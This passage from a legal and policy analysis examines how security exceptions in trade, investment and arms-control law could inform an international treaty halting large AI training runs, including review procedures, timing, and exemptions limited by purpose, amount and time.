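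### Later rulings

Saudi Arabia partly failed the plausibility test in 2020. It had cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and accused Qatar of supporting terrorism. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting programmes from beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to defend its rights, and the authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has the same security exception.

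The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* followed the method used in 2019 and found an emergency. It accepted the security defence for stopping Qatari companies from hiring Saudi lawyers, because Saudi Arabia had ended almost all dealings with Qatar. It rejected the defence for letting a commercial pirate go unpunished. The piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries, so the panel could not see how tolerating it protected Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments ended the dispute in 2022 after repairing their relations.

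In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States at an earlier step, the existence of an emergency. The United States had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium in 2018, arguing that a world glut was weakening industries its armed forces relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be grave enough to affect how states deal with one another, and that excess steel capacity was not. Another panel reached a similar conclusion about a US rule, adopted after Beijing tightened its control over Hong Kong, that goods from the territory must carry the label "China". The panel recognised the concern about Hong Kong but did not find that the situation amounted to an emergency.

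The United States rejected the rulings and appealed them in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A panel report is not binding while an appeal is pending, so the appeals left the rulings without binding force. The United States kept the tariffs and raised them to 50 per cent for most countries in June 2025.

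These cases show that panels don't just accept a government's security claims and can, at least sometimes, tell a security measure from a pretext. They are weaker evidence that governments will comply with rulings, since the United States, the largest economy, lost and kept its measures in place.

### The American position in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration filed the appeals, and the Trump administration has since tried to change the law, including the security exception in its list of reforms in *On WTO Reform*, a US paper from December 2025. According to congressional testimony by Shaw (2026), the administration used the package to reassert that the exception was always self-judging and not reviewable by panels.

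In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI and of the matching clauses in the agreements on services and intellectual property. Under this interpretation, a panel would not review a member's invocation of the exception and would only "note" it in its report, according to a passage quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Russia had asked for the same treatment in its dispute with Ukraine. Adopting an authoritative interpretation requires the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 governments.

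The proposal went to the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon that month, where ministers agreed on relatively little, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026). In May the American ambassador expressed disappointment that members had not delivered "key outcomes" (Barloon, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*). The United States has defended full self-judgement under two presidents from different parties, so its negotiators would probably demand it in a halt treaty too.

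### Which reading is better

Supporters of full self-judgement point to the text, which the 2019 panel conceded could be read that way, and to the document of September 1947. They also argue that a state cannot easily prove a threat to a tribunal when doing so would mean disclosing what it learned from a spy, and that trade specialists may be poor judges of such evidence. During the Falklands dispute, the United States argued that no country could join the GATT if membership meant giving up every means of protecting itself except force. American officials also warn that a court that rules on war and peace will lose the authority it needs for ordinary trade cases.

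Defenders of partial review reply that a list has no effect if the invoking state can ignore it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that neither the wording nor the negotiating history supports full self-judgement. As for the worry about secrets, the 2019 panel relied on UN resolutions and other public facts, and Russia won without revealing any intelligence. A government facing a less visible threat would have to explain more, but partial review would not automatically force it to disclose secrets.

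Partial review seems to me the better interpretation of Article XXI, mainly because the American reading makes most of paragraph (b) pointless. The drafting history is too mixed to settle the question by itself. But the American reading better predicts how the United States will respond when it loses a dispute.

*Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a 2020 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, credits the 2019 panel with closing a major loophole while deferring considerably to Russia on the measures themselves. The United States called the panel's report "seriously flawed", even though the panel had ruled for Russia, which had invoked the exception.

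The drafters of a new treaty can avoid this dispute by stating separately who decides whether an emergency exists, whether an interest is essential and whether a training run is necessary. If the United States will accept only full self-judgement, it is better to find that out during the negotiations than in the first emergency.

### Where the analogy with trade breaks down

A trade restriction does damage for as long as it lasts, and a government can lift it. The WTO's remedies assume this: a panel asks the losing state to bring its measure into line with the rules from then on, and a trading partner can offset continuing losses with restrictions of its own. Training does not work this way. The ministry's cyber-defence run would take about two and a half weeks, and afterwards the model would exist. The government could promise to delete it, but inspectors could hardly be certain that no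 copy remained, and the engineers would keep what they had learned. Review after the event would then establish only that the run had been unlawful. (Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling.)

The 2019 ruling's division of questions between the panel and the state is also a poor fit for a halt. Panels look for bad faith, which makes sense in trade, where the usual abuse is a government protecting its steel or shoe industry and calling it defence. Under a halt, the danger comes just as much from sincere governments. A ministry that trained a model because it honestly feared a cyberattack would pass every part of the test, since the intrusion is real, the power grid is an essential interest and a model that repairs weaknesses is a plausible response. The tribunal could not then ask the most important question for a halt, which is whether post-training an existing model,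 or a run a tenth as large, would have been enough.

Under the panel's definition, commercial competition from a rival's AI programme could not count as an emergency, even if a country feared losing its lead in a very valuable industry. A military programme has a stronger claim because it directly affects defence interests. If the programme coincided with a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, a government could argue that it faced heightened tension or even latent armed conflict.

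The panel's reasoning gives some grounds for resisting this argument. The panel quoted a dictionary definition of an emergency as something that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action". A rivalry that the parties knew about when they signed the treaty is not unexpected, and the treaty's purpose would be to contain it. A government that cited a programme rather than a war as the emergency would also have to explain the threat in more detail. The 2022 panels might well have asked for evidence that relations had deteriorated.

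The discovery of a large secret training run would be much harder to dismiss. Most people would call it an emergency, because it would be sudden, it would affect military planning, and other governments might have only weeks to respond. But if the exception allowed every party to start training in response, it would suspend the halt when the halt was under the most strain.

Even a lawful invocation could have this effect. One state's exempt training run changes the military outlook for its rival, which then has its own emergency and can invoke the exception too. Since the 2019 panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, even the state that started the sequence could rely on the resulting tension. A sequence like this in trade leaves both countries poorer, but under a halt it would restart the race, with both states invoking the exception lawfully.

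A treaty that copied Article XXI word for word would also include its exception for supplies to a military establishment, which applies even without an emergency. The case note in the *American Journal of International Law* describes this exception as a potential major loophole, because armed forces need many ordinary goods. They also need chips, data centres and models, so a halt with this wording would come close to having a military exemption. The United States already treats advanced AI chips as a security matter. It restricted their export to China in October 2022, and when China complained to the WTO that December, the United States replied that WTO dispute settlement could not review questions of national security.

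The other problem is Article XXI(a), which lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A trade agreement can work when a member keeps a few secrets, because customs officers and exporters notice most restrictions anyway. Under a halt, other governments might learn of a training run only from inspectors or spies. A party with the same right could close its data centres to inspectors without claiming an emergency or admitting that it was training anything.

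States have long used Article XXI with restraint, which is the most encouraging part of the analogy, and some of that restraint might carry over to a treaty on AI training. A government that invoked the exception to train one model would know that its rivals could do the same. American officials had a similar worry about their farm exports in 1951. But a trading country deals with many partners in thousands of products, and gains little from any one abuse. A state that expected a single training run to give it a decisive military advantage would have far more to gain, and might not expect its rivals to have time to copy it. Restraint has weakened since 2018 even in trade, where states have less to gain from abusing the exception.

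## Choosing who judges an invocation, and how fast

A halt treaty with a security exception needs a rule on who decides whether a government may use it. The GATT leaves this unclear. Clauses in other treaties range from those meant to prevent judges from reviewing the decision to those that leave it entirely to a judge, and courts have ruled on most of these wordings.

### Closing review altogether

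The United States tried to rule out review in a trade agreement it signed with Colombia in 2006. The agreement's security exception covers any measure a country "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and doesn't limit this to listed circumstances as the GATT does. A footnote adds that if a country invokes the exception, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies".

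A claim by American investors tested the footnote. They were developing a property near Medellín that a convicted drug trafficker had once owned, and in 2016 Colombian prosecutors began proceedings to seize it. The investors filed their claim in January 2019 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Colombia first defended the seizure as a matter of public welfare and raised the security exception only late in the case. It then argued that the tribunal had to accept the invocation without examining it, and the US government sided with Colombia.

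The tribunal in ICSID's *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) disagreed. It held that states can put a decision beyond review only if they do so explicitly. India did this in a 2005 agreement with Singapore and in a 2009 declaration with Colombia. Both texts call security decisions "non-justiciable" and add that no tribunal may review their merits. The American footnote doesn't use the word "non-justiciable", and the tribunal reasoned that a tribunal told to "find" something still has a finding to make. A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, highlights the same comparison with India's agreements.

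The tribunal then applied much the same good-faith test as the WTO panel in Russia's case and found that Colombia met it. Fighting organised crime counted as a security interest, and the seizure was plausibly connected to it. Whether another measure would have worked better was irrelevant. The tribunal dismissed the claim without deciding whether Colombia had treated the investors lawfully, and it awarded no compensation.

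The footnote therefore made no difference to the test, which is odd, because lawyers normally assume that words in a treaty have some effect. Another tribunal might read the footnote differently. During the negotiations an American official had said that courts could not review an invocation, but the tribunal took this as evidence of what one side wanted. If the United States and China both wanted a halt treaty to prevent review of invocations, they would do better to copy India's wording.

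The governments would then have to police each other, which is how the United States said its agreement with Colombia should work. Under a halt, each government would judge the other's training run from its own intelligence, with no neutral finding of fact and possibly only days to react.

A drafter should assume that states will again dispute whether a security exception can be reviewed. Direk (2019), in *GATT Article XXI, the Continuous Quest for Clarifying its Material Scope*, argued after the Russia ruling that panels' power to review one should no longer be in dispute. Colombia and the United States have since disputed the point at ICSID, and in March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to end such review.

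### Good-faith review

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had already applied a good-faith test in a dispute between Djibouti and France. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for the records of a French investigation into the death in Djibouti of the French magistrate Bernard Borrel. A 1986 convention obliged the two countries to help with each other's criminal investigations, but either could refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

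In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted France's refusal to hand over a case file. It held that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith. The court read the French judge's written reasons and checked that the convention allowed reasons of that kind. They did not explain why France could not send part of the file with passages blacked out. The court inferred from France's pleadings that intelligence material ran through the whole file, though it acknowledged that it did not know what the file contained.

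A tribunal that reviewed a training run this way would rely heavily on the defence ministry's own account and, like a WTO panel, would have little basis for asking whether a smaller run would be enough.

The convention also required a state to give reasons for a refusal, but France's letter to Djibouti gave none. The court said that merely citing the relevant article would not have been enough, and that a brief explanation lets a state show it is acting in good faith. France could still rely on the exception, however, and Djibouti's only remedy was the court's statement that France had broken the rule. A halt treaty could easily do better by providing that an invocation without reasons has no effect.

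One of the judges, Keith, gave good faith more content in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, which quotes an earlier ruling that a state must apply a treaty reasonably and "in such a manner that its purpose can be realized". That standard would be demanding under a halt, whose purpose is to prevent large training runs. But an exception exists to allow something the treaty otherwise forbids, so a ministry could reply that the drafters had already accepted some harm to that purpose. Djibouti also argued from a treaty's purpose, citing its 1977 treaty of friendship with France, and the court answered that a spirit of friendship could not stop a state from using an exception it had negotiated. A halt treaty's preamble would carry more weight because it belongs to the same text as the express exception, but it would probably not defeat that exception either.

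### Letting the court decide what is necessary

Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ in 1984 over American support for rebels and the mining of its ports. A 1956 treaty between the two countries had a security exception for measures "necessary" to protect a country's essential security interests. The court contrasted this wording with the GATT's exception, which covers action a country "considers necessary". As the ICSID tribunal recounts, the ICJ concluded from the difference that the court, not the United States, could decide what was necessary.

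In 1986 the ICJ ruled that neither the mining nor the American trade embargo met that test. The United States had criticised Nicaragua's policies for years, and the court saw no evidence that they had become a threat to essential security in May 1985, when the embargo began. The same reasoning would help rebut a government that called a rival's long-running AI programme a sudden emergency.

In response to these rulings, the United States has generally included the phrase "it considers necessary" in its later treaties, so American negotiators would know what they were giving up if they agreed to leave it out of a halt treaty.

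The word "necessary" can also be read more or less strictly. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Several tribunals applied that test to a treaty exception after Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, and review committees later faulted them for confusing the customary rule with the treaty's. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India*, the tribunal said that a government did not have to prove its measure was the only way, but that tribunals could not defer to its judgement without limit. A drafter who wants a strict test should therefore spell it out in the treaty.

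Under the customary rule, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The WTO panel treated such a contribution as irrelevant in Russia's case, but this limit is especially useful for a halt. A broad version would disqualify everyone, because both sides in an arms race usually contribute to the tension. A narrower version could bar a state from relying on an emergency caused by its own breach of the halt.

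### The European Union's arms exception

The EU combines a self-judging phrase with fairly close court review. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, provided they concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, as defined in a list the member states drew up in 1958. The measures must not distort competition in goods that are not specifically military.

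The EU's Court of Justice makes a government prove that it needs the security exception. In 1999 Spain failed to justify a tax exemption for arms. In 2008 the court ruled against Italy, which had for years bought Agusta helicopters for its police, coastguard and other services without inviting competing bids. Military use of the helicopters was only a possibility, and Italy could have held a competition while keeping its information confidential. A ministry's case for training a model in secret often has the same two weaknesses, since the model may have civilian uses and inspectors can protect secrets.

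Under Article 348, the European Commission or another member state can skip the usual preliminary steps and go straight to court if it believes a government is misusing the exception. The court rules behind closed doors. The Commission did this in April 1994 against Greece, which had imposed a trade embargo on its new neighbour, now North Macedonia. In June the court refused to suspend the embargo while it considered the case. Greece lifted the embargo in October 1995 after a diplomatic agreement, and the court never decided the case.

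The EU's system has worked less well for everyday purchases. Governments used the arms exception so routinely that in 2009 the EU adopted a separate directive for defence procurement, which allows more secrecy. Governments have still awarded many large contracts outside it. This should worry anyone drafting a halt, because it happened even among close allies with a powerful common court. A case against a government also can start only if someone knows about the contract and is willing to complain.

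The burden of proof and the closed hearings are worth copying in a treaty to halt training. The list is less so, because a list of exempt training purposes would quickly go out of date and a general-purpose model could fit almost any entry.

### Rulings that arrive after the model

None of these courts works fast enough for AI training.

| Dispute | Complaint | Ruling | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
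| Nicaragua v. United States (ICJ) | April 1984 | June 1986 | 26 months |
| Djibouti v. France (ICJ) | January 2006 | June 2008 | 29 months |
| Ukraine v. Russia, transit (WTO) | September 2016 | April 2019 | 31 months |
| Turkey v. United States, steel and aluminium (WTO) | August 2018 | December 2022 | 52 months |
| Seda v. Colombia (ICSID) | January 2019 | June 2024 | 65 months |

In the time Ukraine waited for its ruling, the ministry could complete more than 50 of its planned 17-day runs, one after another, on its 2,000 H100s. If it spent that whole time training a single model, it would use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 160 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

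At the same efficiency, a larger data centre with 20,000 H100s would finish the ministry's run in under two days, and one with 100,000 would finish it in a little over eight hours. Very large clusters are usually less efficient, so the real times would be somewhat longer, but still too short for any court to hold a full hearing.

Courts can issue interim orders before they decide a case. In May 1984 the ICJ ordered the United States to stop mining Nicaragua's ports, a month after Nicaragua asked. In March 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the court issued an order within a day. Arizona executed him anyway, and the court did not rule that such orders are binding until 2001. An interim order against a training run could fail in the same way, since the run might finish before the government complied.

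The MIRI draft's dispute procedure is much faster than a court. A party that suspects a breach notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues shortened the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day reply period because AI development moves quickly, and they suggest even five days may be too long.

Whether five days is too long to wait for an explanation depends on the number of chips. In that time, 2,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, just below the draft's limit of 10^24. If a rival complained on the day the run began, the explanation would be due before the run became illegal. With 100,000 H100s, a run could cross the limit in under three hours and finish before the government had to acknowledge the complaint. The rival would also have to notice the run before complaining, which could take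 longer than the training.

The deadlines cover only the exchange of messages. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council to step in, but the council has no deadline for its decision. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Without a deadline, a government that feared a dangerous model was days away would have little reason to wait.

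### Deciding before the run starts

Since no one can undo a training run, the safest rule is to require approval before it begins. The MIRI draft already does this for permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP. But it requires consent from both the United States and China, so in an emergency either country could veto a run the other wanted in response to a threat, even though the vetoing country might have caused that threat.

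Automatic suspension is a milder version. A government could invoke the exception at any time, but the ban would stay in force until a reviewer had decided or a deadline had passed. If the training run may begin at the deadline, the government can get it started by delaying the review, for example by handing over its evidence late. A rival can also use delay to block the run if the ban continues past the deadline, but only if it has the power to hold up the reviewer. Continuing the ban is the better default for a halt, because a wrongly delayed run can still take place later.

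A serious objection to suspension is that it would delay the ministry during an attack on its country's power grid. But a government also has to prepare training data and test the finished model, so an emergency that cannot wait ten days can rarely wait for a new model either. The ministry could spend the ten days post-training an existing model within the limits. It could also make up much of the delay by borrowing chips. If it waited ten days and then trained on 20,000 H100s, it would have its model after about 12 days, sooner than if it had started immediately on 2,000.

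A technical panel could plausibly decide within ten days if it had standing members and a narrow task. It would determine how large the run was, whether the emergency was real, and whether post-training or a smaller new model would meet the need, without having to judge whether a country's foreign policy was justified. Good-faith review leaves out the question about alternatives, which engineers are better placed than judges to answer. Engineers might still disagree about what a smaller model could do, and on a ten-day deadline they would often have to decide on weak evidence, so the treaty has to say who bears the burden of proof.

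The MIRI draft already lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A panel could approve emergency training runs in a similar way, but a month would be long enough to finish a run, so political leaders would have to confirm the approval before training began.

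The parties could instead vote. That can be very quick, and a government might find it easier to accept a decision from other governments than from a panel of experts. But votes tend to follow alliances, as Czechoslovakia's defeat over American export controls in 1949 suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses voting better, by letting one state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accusing nor the accused state votes. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this convention but require their council to agree by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites.

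### A judge for the two strongest parties

The same problem affects the council's rulings on disputes, because the council can find a violation only if the United States and China both agree. These two countries are also the most likely to want a large military training run. Excluding the accused party from the decision, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not help in a council of two, because only the accused party's rival would be left to decide.

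An outside court would be more neutral, but it can hear a case only if both sides consent. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case after the ICJ ruled that it had jurisdiction, and then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority. China does not accept that authority either, and it rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Even a cooperative government can take time to consent. France agreed to the Djibouti case more than six months after Djibouti filed it. Under a halt treaty, states would have to consent to the court's jurisdiction when they sign.

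A standing panel made up mostly of outsiders seems more realistic. Before the treaty took effect, the United States and China might each name one member and jointly choose five more from other countries. In an American or Chinese case, the two national members could question witnesses and protect secrets, but only the other five would vote. International courts already mix neutral judges with national ones. In the Djibouti case, the ICJ's French judge stood aside, and France and Djibouti each chose a judge.

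The United States and China might both refuse even this, and neither would easily trust panelists from other countries. China could object that most countries with enough AI expertise are American allies, and the United States could object that China has economic influence over many of the rest. Agreeing on five panelists would be hard, but probably easier before anyone knew whose training run they would judge first.

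A panel could not force the United States or China to obey, but it could give other governments an independent finding before the training started, while they still had time to respond. Such a finding would be useful even between rivals. Without it, an American government that learned of a Chinese training run would have to either accept China's explanation or assume the worst.

### A sample clause and ways around it

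A short clause could combine the burden of proof from EU law with a duty to give reasons and a decision before training:

1. In an emergency, a party may carry out a training run above the limit if the panel approves the run before it begins.
2. The party gives the panel its reasons, the location and number of the chips, and the planned number of operations. A request without reasons has no effect.
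3. The party defines its own essential security interests in good faith. It must prove that the emergency exists, that its own breach of this treaty did not cause it, and that no permitted run would meet the need.
4. The panel decides within ten days. If it does not decide, the ban continues to apply.

The ministry could try to get around this by doing most of the training in advance. It could train a new model to just under 10^24 FLOP, with the inspectors' approval, and then claim an emergency that required it to continue. The panel would be judging what looked like a modest extension of a lawful run. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including any training before the request.

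The ministry could also manipulate the test of alternatives, because it would normally run the test itself. It could post-train an existing model on poor data, report that the result was too weak, and cite this as proof that it needed a larger run. The panel's staff would have to repeat the test, which takes time and requires access to some of the ministry's data. If the ministry refused access on grounds of secrecy, its request would fail under the third paragraph. A government in a real emergency might then decide to train without permission.

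A ministry might also avoid the clause by describing a model that finds weaknesses in power-grid software as a safety project and applying for one of the MIRI draft's permits for safety evaluations. The two powers can veto each other's permits, but they might agree to approve each other's projects. The treaty could close this route by sending every run with a military sponsor to the panel, whatever its stated purpose.

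Finally, a government could stop the panel from working by refusing to agree on new members, much as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Under the fourth paragraph the ban would stay in place, so this would not help a government that wanted to train, but it would help one that wanted to block its rival or have an excuse to declare the procedure broken. Members should therefore stay in office until their successors take over.

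## Limiting an exemption by purpose, amount and time

A panel that judges emergency training runs one at a time could still approve so many that the halt no longer prevents much training, even if no one violates it. A treaty can guard against this by limiting what an exemption is for, how much it covers and how long it lasts. Older treaties have tried each of these limits. Exemptions for a pesticide, nerve agents and submarine fuel have stayed small so far, while those for scientific whaling, underground nuclear tests and military emissions have let much of the restricted activity continue.

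### The pesticide exemption that shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. It also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that qualified as "critical".

A government that wants a critical-use exemption has to nominate each use, in tonnes, for a particular year. It must show that losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative exists and that existing stocks cannot meet the need. A committee of specialists checks the nomination and recommends the full amount, a smaller amount or none. The treaty's parties then decide, and any permission they give lapses at the end of the nominated year. According to EPA's *Critical Use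 Exemption Information*, a full round in the United States took up to three years from the growers' applications.

The amounts below, except the 2025 figure, come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The parties approved the 2025 figure later.

| Year | Approved for all developed countries (tonnes) | Of which United States |
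| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The total approved under the exemption fell by 96 per cent between 2005 and 2013, although in 2005 the ban could reasonably have been called a failure. Governments had submitted more than 140 nominations for a total of 18,704 tonnes, and the parties cut this by only 14 per cent. The American share alone was more than a third of what the United States had used in 1991. The total for developing countries also fell after their own deadline, from 333 tonnes in 2015 to 19 in 2023.

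The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where concern about groundwater ruled out the other fumigants. In *Decision XXXVI/8*, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the nursery 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to request more for 2026. Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled this kind of soil treatment in June 2025, as Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). UNEP's list of volumes for the expert panel's 2026 report no longer includes an evaluation of critical uses.

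Much of the decline came from growers switching to other fumigants, steam, grafted plants and soil-free cultivation. The rules pushed them to switch, because each government had to explain again every year why its farmers could not do what farmers elsewhere were doing. Nominating countries also had to avoid increases and show that they were running research programmes on alternatives. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXV/15* repeated the research requirement for developed countries.

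The decline looks somewhat steeper than it was because the protocol limits production and imports, and does not count gas that companies had stored before the deadline. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the entire US exemption for 2005. TEAP warns that falling exemptions therefore do not prove that farmers adopted alternatives, and suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks remain. A halt on AI training would have the same problem with models that developers finished, or almost finished, before it took effect.

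The protocol has another methyl bromide exemption, for fumigating traded goods to stop pests from crossing borders. It has no ceiling and needs no yearly approval, and each government decides which treatments qualify. Use under this exemption has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year, while the exemption with a yearly limit shrank. The two aren't fully comparable, because many importing countries require this fumigation and good alternatives to it are scarcer.

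### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets armed forces keep some of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, so that they can test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these agents in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts that those purposes justify. It must make all but small quantities of them at a single small facility that it declares and opens to inspectors.

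This exemption never expires, and no outside body approves each use. It relies instead on a one-tonne ceiling, which is plenty for testing masks but almost useless for fighting a war. By comparison, states that joined the convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, roughly 40,000 of them Russian.

The ceiling does little against attacks that need only small amounts. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin, and the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, which Britain attributed to Russia, took far less.

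Elsewhere the convention relies on purpose alone, which has caused more trouble. It allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", in types and quantities that fit the purpose, but sets no numerical limit. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Governments argued for years over whether law enforcement covered such chemicals. It took the parties until 2021 to decide, by a divided vote, that it does not cover spraying them into the air.

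### Submarine fuel outside inspection

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons may use nuclear material for military purposes other than weapons, chiefly to power submarines. The standard inspection agreement, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies to material in "peaceful nuclear activities" and so excludes naval fuel. InDepthNews traces this gap to Italy and Germany, which then helped write paragraph 14, the rule that governs it.

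Paragraph 14 requires a state to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the military activity and to promise not to make weapons with the material. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the material outside inspection. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

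These limits are weaker than they look. The paragraph sets no maximum quantity. The IAEA has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it cannot approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it. An American-type submarine reactor can run for more than 30 years on one load of weapons-grade uranium, so the exemption period could last for decades. Outside experts estimate the load at several hundred kilograms, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

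Nobody knows how well paragraph 14 would work, because no state has yet taken material out of inspection under it. In 1987 Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines, but it dropped the plan two years later. Three countries are now preparing to use the paragraph or a close equivalent.

Australia is furthest along politically. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping it acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. In June 2026 Australia was still consulting with the IAEA on a paragraph 14 arrangement, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by the Australian mission in Vienna. The IAEA's director general will send the finished text to the agency's Board of Governors "for appropriate action", which could mean a vote or just a discussion.

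Brazil is building its own submarine and falls under a separate agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. Article 13 of that agreement calls for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use. Brazil (2026) told an NPT conference in May that it had been consulting both agencies about these procedures since 2022, and reported progress but no final text. It also said the submarine would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment.

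In September 2026 the IAEA said that South Korea had also formally asked for consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*, the Australian mission's index of its statements, shows that the board had separate agenda items for all three countries by 18 November. At the board's November meeting, China's ambassador argued that the board and all the member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

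More than 50 years after governments agreed on the paragraph, they still disagree about who has to approve an arrangement. This mattered little while nobody was close to using the exemption. A halt treaty should name the approving body from the start, because the first request for an exemption would probably come much sooner.

### Whaling for science

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government itself sets the number and conditions, and whaling under the permits is exempt from the rest of the treaty. The convention also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold.

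In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan had killed 840 whales for research in the 31 years before that, by Australia's count. It began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed about 6,700 minke whales there over the next 18 years. A larger programme followed in 2005 with a target of about 850 minke whales a year. The commission's scientists reviewed the plans, but their advice did not bind Japan.

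Australia took Japan to the ICJ, which ruled in March 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that the second programme broke the moratorium. The court held that whether whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It accepted that the programme involved scientific research and, without judging Japan's motives, asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

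The court found that Japan had barely studied whether it could learn the same things without killing whales, and had not properly justified its sample sizes. When its catch fell far below the target, Japan did not revise its research plan. The programme had no end date. After eight years, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales.

By the time of the ruling, Japanese ships had killed more than 10,000 minke whales in the Antarctic under research permits. Japan cancelled the programme, but in late 2015 it started a smaller one with a quota of 333 whales a year. It also stopped accepting the court's authority over disputes about marine life. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ruling improved the law on exemptions limited by purpose, but it did not settle the dispute permanently.

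### Tests underground and emissions nobody has to report

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Any party could keep testing underground as often as it liked, provided no radioactive debris spread beyond its borders.

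The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out about 570 nuclear tests by the end of 1963, and they carried out almost 1,180 more before stopping in the early 1990s. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty cut radioactive fallout sharply, which was much of its purpose, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons. With less fallout, the public put less pressure on governments for a complete ban. Governments did not conclude one until 1996, and it has yet to enter into force. A halt that ended public releases of large AI models while secret training continued could have a similar effect.

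A 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union added a limit of 150 kilotons for each underground test. It did not limit the number of tests, and 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, is enough to develop most modern warheads.

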